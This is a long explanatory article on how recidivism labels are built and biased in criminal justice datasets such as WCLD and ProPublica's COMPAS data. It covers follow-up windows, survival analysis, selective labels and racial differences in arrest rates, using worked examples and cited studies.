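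It's less clear which part of a prison sentence the data include. In felony cases, Wisconsin judges usually impose a bifurcated sentence, a period of confinement followed by a period of extended supervision in the community. A Wisconsin law on violent felonies committed with a firearm sets minimum lengths for the confinement portion alone, so court staff have good reason to record the two parts separately. But a dataset could contain either the length of confinement or the length of the whole sentence.

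Suppose a judge imposes one year of confinement and two years of supervision. If the sentence-length field contains only the confinement, the extended label has a three-year window. If it contains the three-year total, the sentence is over the two-year cutoff and the extended label is missing. The 180-day label is missing either way.

Class I felonies, the least serious of the lettered classes, can be used to check whether the field holds only confinement or the total sentence. WisLawHelp gives their maximum as 3.5 years in total, including 1.5 years of confinement. If the field holds only confinement, people whose most serious charge is a Class I felony should rarely be above the two-year cutoff, but many could be if it holds the total. WCLD has about 74,000 of these cases, so the pattern should be easy to see, even if extra penalties for repeat offenders produce a few exceptions.

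Taking the longest sentence creates another error when someone must serve several sentences one after the other. If a woman gets two consecutive terms of 150 days, she may spend 300 days in jail, but the field contains 150. She keeps her 180-day label despite having only 430 days at liberty. Such cases are common enough to have raised a legal question. In an opinion that the Wisconsin Legislature prints alongside the statute, the state's attorney general advised that people with consecutive terms of less than a year each should serve them in county jail, even if the total is over a year. Adding up the terms would fix this case but would overstate the time served by people whose sentences run at the same time.

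The rule for houses of correction can also understate a sentence. The builders used house of correction days only if the jail days were zero. If a case has 10 days of jail for one charge and 300 days in a house of correction for another, the field contains 10.

A larger problem may be that each WCLD row covers the sentence in one case, while the person may also be in custody for another. Suppose a man is sentenced on the same day to 90 days for theft in one case and three years in prison for robbery in another. Under the statute, as Justia reproduces it, he serves both sentences in state prison. The robbery row has no label under either rule, but the theft row gets a label under both because its sentence is only 90 days. Its 180-day label will probably be 0, although he may have spent the whole two years in prison.

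A user can find some of these rows through the pseudonymous identifier that links each defendant's cases. If the same person has another case from around the same time with a long sentence, the label in the short-sentence row is suspect. The file gives only each case's filing year, so the user can't work out exactly how the sentences overlapped. Dropping every suspect row would be cautious but would also remove some people who had already finished the longer sentence.

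WCLD has another variable that might help, "not_detained". Ash and colleagues write that a 0 means the defendant was detained in the case, while a 1 means "released, probation or sentence". It's odd that "sentence" counts as not detained. Comparing the variable with the sentence lengths might show whether some people went into custody without any recorded days, in which case they would pass both cutoffs by mistake.

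### Windows that outlast the records

The 180-day label fits within the period the records cover, but the extended label needs more time. A person sentenced to two years in December 2018 has a window that ends in December 2022, two years after the records stop.

The records can miss the new case against the man with the 18-month sentence, depending on when the judge sentenced him. If the judge sentenced him in June 2015, his new case in month 40 came in October 2018, and the records include it. If the judge sentenced him in June 2018, the new case came in October 2021, after Ash and colleagues had finished collecting data, so the records don't include it.

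They don't say how they handled incomplete follow-up windows. Setting all such labels to missing would be safest. But they give only sentence length as a reason for a missing value in the extended label, so they most likely recorded a 0 when they found no new case, which would understate reoffending in the most recent years.

The number of people affected depends on sentence length. For a sentence of S days, the window is incomplete if judgment came fewer than S days before the end of 2018. This includes only December 2018 judgments for a 30-day sentence, but all 2017 and 2018 judgments for a two-year sentence.

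Of the 49,600 people who have an extended label but no 180-day label, roughly 2,600 would have incomplete windows if their cases were spread evenly over 19 years and their sentences averaged one year. That is about 0.2% of all cases with an extended label, too few to change the overall base rate much. But they are concentrated in the last two years of the dataset and among people with the longest sentences that the extended rule allows. Researchers often test a model on the newest cases to see how it would perform in the future, and a study of people leaving prison would focus on this group.

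Users can reduce the problem by leaving out recent cases, but they have to go by the year of filing. A case filed in 2015 might not end until 2017, so stopping at 2016 would still include some people with incomplete windows. Stopping at 2014 would include fewer but discard four years of data. Ash and colleagues have the original dates and could solve this more precisely by releasing a flag for every window that runs past the end of the records.

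## Counting time at liberty instead

Cutoffs and extended windows are workarounds for datasets like WCLD that lack release dates. A researcher who knows when each person entered and left custody can count only the days that person was free to reoffend.

ProPublica got those dates from the Broward County sheriff's jail records for January 2013 to April 2016 and from Florida Department of Corrections prison records. Defendants spent 623 days out of custody on average, but the standard deviation was 329 days, so some had far more opportunity to reoffend than others.

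ProPublica used the custody dates in a separate analysis of 10,314 defendants. It counted each defendant as "at risk" from the day of the COMPAS screening until a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever came first. While defendants were incarcerated, ProPublica removed them from the risk set, which is the group of people who could have a new offence on a given day.

This means splitting each person's history into rows. Suppose a man answers the COMPAS questionnaire on day 0 and goes home, spends days 40 to 130 in jail, and commits a new offence on day 400. He gets one row for days 0 to 40, which ends without an offence, and another for days 130 to 400, which ends with one. He is compared with someone who reoffends on day 300, but not with someone who reoffends on day 100, because he is in jail that day. ProPublica ended up with about 13,300 rows. According to its code notes, which Berkeley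 D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm* reproduces, it dropped 32 rows in which the jail data showed a period ending before it began.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Barenstein used it to include people with incomplete follow-up. The table shows ten invented defendants. For those without a new charge, the records ended on the day shown. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table counts only days at liberty, whereas ProPublica also counted days in custody.

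| Person | COMPAS score | Days at liberty | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 100 | Yes |
| B | High | 200 | Yes |
| C | High | 300 | No |
| D | High | 400 | Yes |
| E | High | 500 | No |
| F | Low | 250 | Yes |
| G | Low | 450 | No |
| H | Low | 600 | No |
| I | Low | 700 | Yes |
| J | Low | 1,000 | No |

A survival curve gives the estimated share of people who still have no new charge after a given time. The usual method, Kaplan–Meier, lowers the curve at each new charge by the fraction of people at risk who were charged. In the high-score group, A is one of five people at risk when charged on day 100, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 80%. B is one of the remaining four when charged on day 200, so it falls to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. C leaves on day 300 without a charge, which doesn't move the curve but reduces the number at risk. Only D and E are left on day 400, so D's charge halves the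 curve to 30%.

An estimated 70% of high-score defendants therefore get a new charge within 400 days at liberty. A yes-or-no label would have given 60% if the builder had labelled C as 0, or 75% if the builder had dropped C.

The hazard is the rate of new events among people who are still at risk. The high-score group had three charges in 1,500 days at liberty (2 per 1,000 days) and the low-score group had two in 3,000 (0.67 per 1,000), so the ratio is 3. ProPublica used a Cox model, which estimates the hazard ratio from who was at risk each time somebody had an event. For these ten people, it would give about 4.4. The two ratios differ because no high-score defendants remain at risk after day 500, so low-score data from later days affect the first ratio but not the Cox estimate.

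In the real data, ProPublica found a hazard ratio of 3.5 for high scores compared with low ones, and its coefficient for medium scores implies a ratio of 2.2. Northpointe's own study had found 5.6 for high scores. ProPublica says high-score defendants were 3.5 times as likely to recidivate, which is slightly imprecise because a hazard ratio compares rates rather than probabilities. If 30% of the low-score group reoffended within two years, a hazard ratio of 3.5 would imply that 71% of the high-score group did (1 − 0.7³·⁵), which is 2.4 times the low-score percentage.

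### Returns to custody for breaking rules

Custody dates don't show what a person would have done at liberty. Suppose a woman on probation misses several appointments and goes back to jail in month 6. Her return to jail is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event of interest or hides whether it would have happened.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people released on the same day, 10 commit a new offence in the first six months. Then 20 of the others go back to custody for breaking rules and stay there. Fourteen of the remaining 70 commit a new offence in the next six months.

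One option is to treat the 20 as censored, as if their records had ended. The survival curve falls to 90% and then to 72% (90% × 56/70), so an estimated 28% would have reoffended within a year if nobody had gone back to custody. This assumes that the 20 would have reoffended at the same rate as the 70 who stayed out, so the estimate includes four offences that never took place. If people who miss appointments are more likely to commit new crimes than those who stayed out, the estimate is too low. The true figure could be anything from 24%, if none of the 20 would have reoffended, to 44%, if all of them would have.

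The other option is to treat the return to custody as an outcome of its own. After a year, 24% of people have a new offence, 20% have a return for breaking rules and 56% have neither. The 24% is called the cumulative incidence, and calculating it requires no guess about whether the 20 people returned to custody would have reoffended. But the figure depends on how strict the probation officers are. If they had sent back 40 people instead of 20, and a fifth of the remaining 50 had reoffended, it would have been 20%, even though nobody's inclination to commit crimes had changed.

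A prison service that wants to know how many new offences to expect under its current rules should use the cumulative incidence. The first estimate is more useful to a researcher comparing two counties with different supervision practices, if its assumption is believable.

### The racial gap among low-risk defendants

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah applied both approaches to the Broward County data to find out whether Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS risk level were rearrested at the same pace. They followed each defendant's first period at liberty after screening until a rearrest for a new offence, a return to custody for any other reason, or the end of the records. Using one period per person keeps the observations independent, but it leaves out offences committed after a second release.

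The group had 8,690 defendants. Police rearrested 2,410 of them, and the other 6,280 were censored. Half of the defendants could have been followed for 27 months or more, and the longest possible follow-up was 39 months.

Their main tool was the log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves. For each day with a rearrest, it calculates how many rearrests to expect in each group if both had the same risk. If 1,200 white and 800 Black defendants are still at risk and police rearrest five people that day, the expected number of white rearrests is three. The test adds up the differences between observed and expected numbers and divides the total by its standard error.

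Researchers normally run this test once, at the end of follow-up. Han and colleagues ran it at every point, which makes a false alarm more likely. To correct for this, they compared the largest deviation at any time with the largest deviations in 2,000 random reshuffles of the race labels within each risk group. The adjusted p-value below is roughly the share of reshuffles that produced a deviation at least as large as the real one.

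| Risk group | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 409 of 2,362 (17.3%) | 492 of 2,179 (22.6%) | 0.0005 |
| Medium | 252 of 799 (31.5%) | 547 of 1,538 (35.6%) | 0.41 |
| High | 147 of 396 (37.1%) | 563 of 1,416 (39.8%) | 0.66 |

In the low-risk group, police rearrested Black defendants sooner and more often than white defendants. The p-value for this difference is 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 reshuffles can give. The gap first became statistically detectable on day 270, about nine months after release.

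The test found no gap in the other two groups, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Those groups contain far fewer white defendants, and the raw difference in the medium group (4.1 percentage points) isn't much smaller than in the low group (5.3). The raw shares don't account for how long each person was followed, so they can't show whether a gap exists.

Han and colleagues then tested whether differences in scores within the low-risk group could explain the finding. "Low" covers scores from 1 to 4, and Black defendants might have clustered at 3 and 4. The gap remained when they compared only people with identical scores, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.033).

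They also moved a random 10% of Black defendants from low to medium risk and a random 10% of white defendants from medium to low. They repeated this 100 times, and the gap remained every time. This check is weaker than it sounds, because removing Black defendants at random doesn't change the average risk of those who remain, and adding about 80 medium-risk white defendants to 2,362 low-risk ones would raise the share of low-risk white defendants rearrested by only about half a percentage point.

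The third check treated a return to custody as a competing event. The cumulative incidence of rearrest in the low-risk group was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants, while returns to custody did not detectably differ by race in any group. This is the most reassuring of the three checks because it means the finding doesn't depend on what the people who went back to custody would have done.

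After adjustment for the charge and other demographic facts, the hazard ratio in the low-risk group was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43). Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap, but also mention differences in enforcement. Because their outcome is rearrest, they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why different windows give different answers

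Han and colleagues argue that the nine-month threshold explains why studies with different fixed windows can reach conflicting conclusions. A study that followed these defendants for six months would have found no significant racial gap within risk levels, while a two-year study would probably have found one.

A constant difference in the risk of rearrest would produce this pattern, though the two groups may instead have started out alike and then diverged. Suppose each group has 2,000 people, and the chance of rearrest each month is 1% in one group and 1.25% in the other from the first day.

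| Window | First group | Second group | Gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.9% | 7.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 21.4% | 26.1% | 4.6 points | 3.4 |

By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant when the last column exceeds 1.96. The gap is significant in the two-year study but not in the six-month study, although the relative risk is the same in both. Day 270 therefore depends partly on the size of the Broward County dataset. With ten times as many defendants, the same test could have detected the same gap much earlier.

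This also means that percentage-point gaps from different windows aren't comparable. Reporting the whole curve avoids the problem, and so does reporting a hazard ratio if the ratio stays roughly constant over time.

### People who never got out

Someone who stays in custody throughout the follow-up period has no days at liberty and never enters the risk set. Leaving these people out would do little harm if judges detained people at random, but judges often detain people because they expect them to reoffend.

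This is the same selective labels problem that WCLD's sentence-length cutoffs create. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the records. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 reoffend, and detains 40. The rate among those released is 20%. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how many of the other 40 reoffended.

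Counting days at liberty corrects for the man who spent three months of his window in jail, because his behaviour during the other months gives some indication of how he would have behaved in those three. It can't correct for the 40 without an assumption about how they compare with the 60.

At sentencing, the problem is different. Most people sent to prison are eventually released, and a researcher with release dates can follow them from then on. But this measures their behavior after prison, when they were older and perhaps changed by the experience. A judge choosing between prison and probation also needs to know what they would have done on probation.

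The assumption that the 40 resemble the 60 is doubtful because judges see things that never reach a dataset. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. It also lists influences that are mostly noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. Someone detained because the judge was tired is a fair match for a similar defendant who was released, but someone detained because the judge noticed a gang tattoo probably isn't.

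Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found signs that judges treat noise as if it were a signal. This is bad for defendants, but it makes some detentions close to random, which is useful for statistical analysis.

### Weighting those who were released

The most common remedy is inverse probability weighting, which uses released people to represent similar people whom judges detained. If judges release a quarter of defendants with a certain age, charge and record, each released defendant of that kind counts four times.

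It requires two assumptions, which Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) set out formally in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The first, "missing at random", is that among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to whether they would reoffend. The gang tattoo violates this assumption. The second, overlap, is that every kind of defendant has some real chance of release. If judges never release a certain kind, there are no released defendants of that kind to count more than once.

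*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is an unreasonable assumption in these settings, because the person deciding who gets a label is trying to predict that label. The better judges are at spotting dangerous defendants, the fewer such defendants will have an outcome on record.

One response is to fill in the missing labels where decision-makers agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this approach as assuming that a case several people consistently reject would have turned out badly. In a bail dataset, everyone whom judges consistently detain would get label 1. That is risky if the model is meant to test whether judges detain too many people, because it learns from labels that assume the judges were right.

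### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method called contraction, which uses a lenient judge's cases to compare a model with a stricter judge.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 27 reoffend. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 17 reoffend. The researcher uses the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and counts the riskiest 20 as detained. If 12 of those 20 reoffended, the remaining 70 include 15 reoffenders. This matches the strict judge's number of releases with two fewer reoffenders, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

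The method doesn't require the dataset to contain everything the judges saw, but the two judges must have had similar defendants. This assumption fails if, for instance, one of them handles the domestic violence cases. The method also gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained, so it can't test a policy of releasing 95%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the judge's identity as an instrumental variable. This assumes that the judge affects who gets released but has no other effect on the outcome. If lenient judges also impose more drug testing or electronic monitoring, their defendants may behave differently for that reason, and the comparison mixes the effect of release with the effect of those conditions.

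### Drawing the causes of missing data

In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) approached the problem with causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The researcher draws the factors that influenced the decision and those that influence the outcome, then works out which quantities they can still estimate from an incomplete dataset.

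If an algorithm made the past decisions from recorded facts alone, the chance of reoffending given those facts can still be estimated correctly. If a judge also used something unrecorded, such as whether the defendant's family came to court, the estimate is still sound as long as family support affects reoffending only through facts in the dataset. If family support affects reoffending directly, the chance can't be estimated correctly, however much data is collected. Both conclusions hold when an algorithm advises the judge, because the judge still sees whether the family came.

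The favourable result for algorithms needs a qualification, because a tool that detains everyone above a fixed score leaves no outcomes for those people, so overlap fails completely for them.

Goel and colleagues mostly study datasets that omit the rejected people, such as loan files that list only approved borrowers. Court datasets are often easier to work with. WCLD, for example, keeps the rows of people with long sentences and leaves only their labels blank, so a researcher can count these people and see what they were convicted of.

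To see how much harm leaving people out of the data could do, Goel and colleagues deleted COMPAS defendants from a training set if a simple model predicted they had a low chance of avoiding recidivism. They then trained several algorithms designed to be fair and tested them on complete data. With one algorithm, the racial gap in the share of people who got a favourable prediction was 12 percentage points after training on the full data and 23 after training on the reduced data. This was the milder kind of selection, because the deletion rule was based on recorded facts.

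Drawing a causal graph doesn't test whether its arrows are correct, but it is useful because the builder has to state whether judges knew something relevant that the dataset lacks. For most court data, judges did have such information. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring it leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

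### Randomised advice and worst-case bounds

Recent work has made more progress by asking narrower questions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk tool, in randomly selected bail hearings and decided the rest without it. The judge could release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail.

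Researchers can calculate the difference between the judge's error rates in the two groups, but not either rate itself, because some errors consist of refusing release to people who would have behaved well. The numbers in the table are invented. For simplicity, everyone in it who gets cash bail stays in jail, though in reality some people pay.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
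| Released, new offence | 150 | 150 |
| Released, no new offence | 600 | 620 |
| Not released | 250 | 230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would not reoffend if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge's errors are 150 + (N − 600) without the tool and 150 + (N − 620) with it. N cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the tool prevents 20 errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

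In the real experiment, interim data on 1,891 cases showed no significant change in the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done alone, but they could only calculate bounds, since the tool sometimes recommended a signature release for people who got cash bail. These people made up 9.4% of the cases that the judge decided without the tool. In each one, either the judge or the tool was right, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Even so, the bounds were narrow enough to conclude that the tool alone made more errors than the judge in predicting missed hearings and new violent offences, because it recommended cash bail too often.

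D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that combining outcomes from both halves of the experiment makes these bounds tighter than those from contraction, which compares an algorithm with the single most lenient decision-maker. The method needs a court willing to randomise, unless the researcher can adjust for how the advice was given out. It compares ways of making decisions and doesn't fill in any individual's missing label.

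Liu, Molinari and Velez go further, using bounds to show that it is sometimes possible to prove a tool can be improved whatever the missing labels are. Suppose judges release 90% of a certain kind of defendant and 5% of those released reoffend. Even if all those detained would have reoffended, the overall rate would be only 14.5% (4.5% + 10%), so a tool that flags all defendants of this kind is wrong about at least 85.5% of them. Their method looks for changes that improve accuracy for both of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, without widening the gap in how often the tool flags each. It makes no assumption about why judges detained anyone, but this version applies only to particular measures of accuracy and fairness. In their October 2026 draft, the software and the first applications to real data were still in development.

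## How unequal recording distorts the label

Even if a builder follows everyone for the whole window and counts their days at liberty correctly, the label still depends on who gets caught, and some reoffenders are much more likely to get caught than others.

### The recording formula

A person can get label 1 by reoffending and ending up in the records, or by ending up there without having reoffended. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, s the chance that the records show a new event for someone who reoffended, and f the chance that they show one for someone who didn't. Then:

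recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Both s and f are lower for convictions than for arrests.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 40% of whom reoffend. No innocent person enters the records in either group (f = 0), but s is 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Chance that a reoffender is recorded | 0.7 | 0.5 |
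| People with label 1 | 280 (28%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders with label 0 | 120 | 200 |

Group A's recorded rate is 1.4 times group B's (0.7 / 0.5), although the two groups reoffend equally often. The dataset would look the same if s were 0.7 in both groups and only 28.6% of group B reoffended.

f is usually small, but it matters when the outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of a group commit a new violent crime, half of them are recorded, and 1% of everyone else is recorded by mistake (f = 1%). The recorded rate is 1% + 0.98% = 1.98%, almost the same as the true rate of 2%, but nearly half of the people with label 1 committed no new violent crime.

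The chance that a reoffender is recorded, s, rises with the number of offences they commit. Suppose police catch 10% of offences in one neighbourhood and 5% in another. Someone who offends once is twice as likely to be recorded in the first. Someone who offends 20 times has an 88% chance of being recorded in the first and a 64% chance in the second, a ratio of only 1.4. Unequal policing therefore distorts the labels of occasional offenders most.

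Rearranging the formula gives a recorded rate of f + (s − f) × p. If s and f are the same for everyone, and s is larger than f, people with a higher p always have a higher recorded rate. The label then understates or overstates reoffending but still ranks people correctly. The ranking can go wrong only when s or f varies between people.

### Calibration and larger datasets

A model is well calibrated if its predictions match the rates in the data. For example, of the people it gives a 28% chance of having label 1, 28% do have it. A model that predicts 28% for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B is perfectly calibrated to the label. It is still wrong about offending, since the true rate is 40% in both groups. A court that detained everyone with a prediction above 25% would detain all of group A and nobody in group B.

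The problem remains even if people with the same score are equally likely to have label 1 in both groups. Suppose 21% of people with a certain score have label 1, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of reoffenders in group A get label 1, but only 50% in group B do, then 30% of the people with that score in group A reoffend (0.21 / 0.7), compared with 42% in group B (0.21 / 0.5).

Unequal recording limits what a common defence of COMPAS can show. According to Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, evidence of racial discrimination disappears when researchers check whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. But that test counts only recorded events as reoffending. Brookings also names the historical outcomes a tool learns from as one of the most concerning possible sources of bias.

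Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the recorded rate, which is 28% for group A. The 95% margin of error around that rate is about 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.09 points with a million. The true rate of 40% is far outside both ranges.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two problems by altering the training data in seven datasets, including COMPAS. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group's cases. In others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, which in the COMPAS data amounts to raising f for Black defendants. They tested the models on unaltered data.

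In the experiment, missing cases led to less discrimination than the fairness literature usually assumes. Wrong labels could do far more harm, especially when other predictors revealed which group a person belonged to. For COMPAS, though, the unaltered test data still contain ProPublica's recorded outcomes, along with their existing errors, so the experiment measures only the effect of errors that the researchers added.

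### Arrests for violent crimes

To find out whether s differs by race, researchers need records of offences that didn't end in an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues used the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, which collects details of each crime known to the police agencies that report to it. These records often include the offender's race, as described by the victim, even when police arrest nobody.

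The data cover 2007 to 2016 in 16 states. The analysis includes incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and excludes cases that police closed by exceptional means. This leaves about 3.5 million incidents, three quarters of them simple assaults. The table gives the share that ended in an arrest.

| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
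| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested white offenders more often for every crime, though the gaps for murder and rape are small. If s depended only on these figures, a label based on violent arrests would understate reoffending by Black people relative to white people.

Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulls down the state figure for Black offenders.

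Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan. It accounts for 36% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 2% of those by white offenders. The arrest rate is 20% in the city and 43% elsewhere. If police arrested both groups at the same rate within each place, the statewide arrest rates would be about 35% for Black offenders and 43% for white offenders. That eight-point gap is more than half of the 14-point gap Fogliato and colleagues found.

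They suggest that arrest rates may be low in places with many Black offenders because police put less effort into less serious crimes when the victims are Black, or because residents distrust the police and cooperate less. They also mention that agencies may record crimes differently. For instance, an agency that leaves out incidents without an arrest will seem unusually good at solving crimes.

Next, they fitted a statistical model for each crime, adjusting for facts such as weapons, injuries and the ages of those involved. White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery but only 3% to 4% higher odds for assault. The differences for murder and rape weren't statistically significant. When the researchers reweighted the data to emphasize different kinds of incident, the estimate for race changed in size and sometimes in direction. It was usually positive when the victim was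 white, but weaker or negative when the victim was Black. These changes are a good reason to distrust any single figure for the effect of race on arrest.

The study also leaves out crimes that the police never heard about, which lower s further. Fogliato and colleagues note that reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. Most of the assaults in their data involve people of the same race, so higher reporting would offset part of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders.

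Another study compared Black and white offenders who had committed a violent crime together, and found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Because they were involved in the same incident, differences in place, victim and reporting can't explain the gap, though people who offend in racially mixed groups may not be typical.

### The case for using violent arrests

Some criminologists see arrests for violent crime as a nearly unbiased measure of offending across races, and Fogliato and colleagues describe three reasons. First, the racial make-up of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crime. If Black people make up the same share of both groups, the average probability of arrest, s, must be about equal for Black offenders and others. Second, earlier studies found that police arrested Black violent offenders less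 often than white ones. Third, officers have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

This argument is reasonable if the question is whether violent arrests greatly exaggerate the difference between Black and white offending on average. The evidence from the 16 states doesn't suggest that they do.

A risk tool, however, makes predictions about individuals, who can differ greatly even when averages are equal. Suppose 40% of the men in two similar groups, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each commit one new simple assault, and the police learn of all of them. About 10% of the Memphis group and 22% of the Nashville group will have a new arrest. A tool trained on data from both cities will probably treat the facts that distinguish the Memphis men as signs of low risk.

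The type of crime matters just as much. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 63% of aggravated assaults and 29% of rapes. If one man has a 30% chance of committing an aggravated assault and another has a 30% chance of committing a rape, their chances of being arrested for it are about 19% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools may therefore underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose. A comparison of racial averages would miss this error because it doesn't depend on race.

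### Drug offences and driving

Drug sales and speeding usually have no victim who calls the police. Officers find most of these offences themselves, so s depends heavily on where they patrol and whom they stop.

For drug offences and driving under the influence, the evidence points more clearly to higher arrest rates for Black people. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses a national survey that asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and driving under the influence. Among men who reported doing any of these in the past year, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested. The survey relies on self-reports and does not cover people in prison.

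Local studies show that geography affects which offences are recorded. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research on drug deliveries in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. They also cite a study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding.

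The British study *Longitudinal predictors of weapon involvement in middle adolescence* (2022) found a similar mismatch for weapons. Ethnic minority and white teenagers did not differ in their reported rates of weapon involvement, although official crime statistics show higher rates of offending among minorities. The mismatch might reflect biased enforcement, but it might also reflect differences in age, in the offences covered or in how honestly people answer. It is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of offences and arrests in the same group.

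A label that counts any new arrest combines drug offences with violent ones, and unequal recording can bias the label in opposite directions for the two. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for selling drugs, but less likely to arrest him for robbery, the net effect on his label depends on which offence he would commit. If the label's builder excludes drug arrests, the net effect can change direction.

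### How much the scores change

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the large literature on how arrest, as a measure of crime, differs by race. They point out that most tests for algorithmic bias in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias this puts into risk tools.

Zilka and colleagues added simulated crimes to real records. They took 10,000 people from court files in Harris County, Texas, and calculated their scores on four tools. Then they compared Black and white people of the same sex and age group with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence.

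Next, they estimated how many offences those arrests represented. If a group has 20 arrests for an offence and surveys suggest that 5% of such offences lead to arrest, the group committed about 400, and 380 are missing from the records. The researchers assigned the missing offences to the group's members at random, weighted towards people with more arrests. They then matched Black and white people again, this time on total offences.

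The table shows how much higher the scores of Black people were, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |

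The gap in scores is larger when people are matched on offences than when they are matched on arrests, because arrest counts already contain the bias. Suppose a Black man and a white man each sell drugs 20 times, and police arrest the Black man twice and the white man once. Matching on arrests would pair the Black man with a white man who had sold drugs about 40 times, and their scores would look consistent. Matching on offences would pair the original two men, and the Black man would have the higher score.

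The figures depend on several guesses. Zilka and colleagues used national arrest rates in place of those for one Texas county, and no public data show how unseen offences are spread among people with different numbers of arrests. The gap between Black and white people remained across the range of values they tried. Multiplying the arrest rates for Black people by up to five roughly doubled the gaps. But they didn't try reducing the racial difference in arrest rates, so this check can't show how small the gaps might be. They found no comparable increase for Hispanic people, possibly because the survey behind the violent and property crime rates was too small to give a separate Hispanic figure.

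The experiment concerns the arrest histories that go into a score, not the recidivism label, but errors in the two reinforce each other. The man with two arrests gets a higher score, and if police continue to arrest him more often, he is also more likely to get label 1. The higher score will then count as correct in a test against rearrest.

### Recent claims about fairness and accuracy

Recent papers still describe the evidence quite differently. *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior* (2025) states that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same offence. The claim fits the evidence on drug offences but is too broad, given the figures for robbery and assault. The paper also cites the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, who attributed racial disparities in US prisons mainly to differences in arrest rates.

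*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* finds that regression models increase the racial bias already present in the COMPAS data. It also argues that if rearrest data are biased, error rates measured against them are a bad way to judge how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. A rule that narrows the gap between groups may seem to reduce accuracy when it is actually correcting for biased records.

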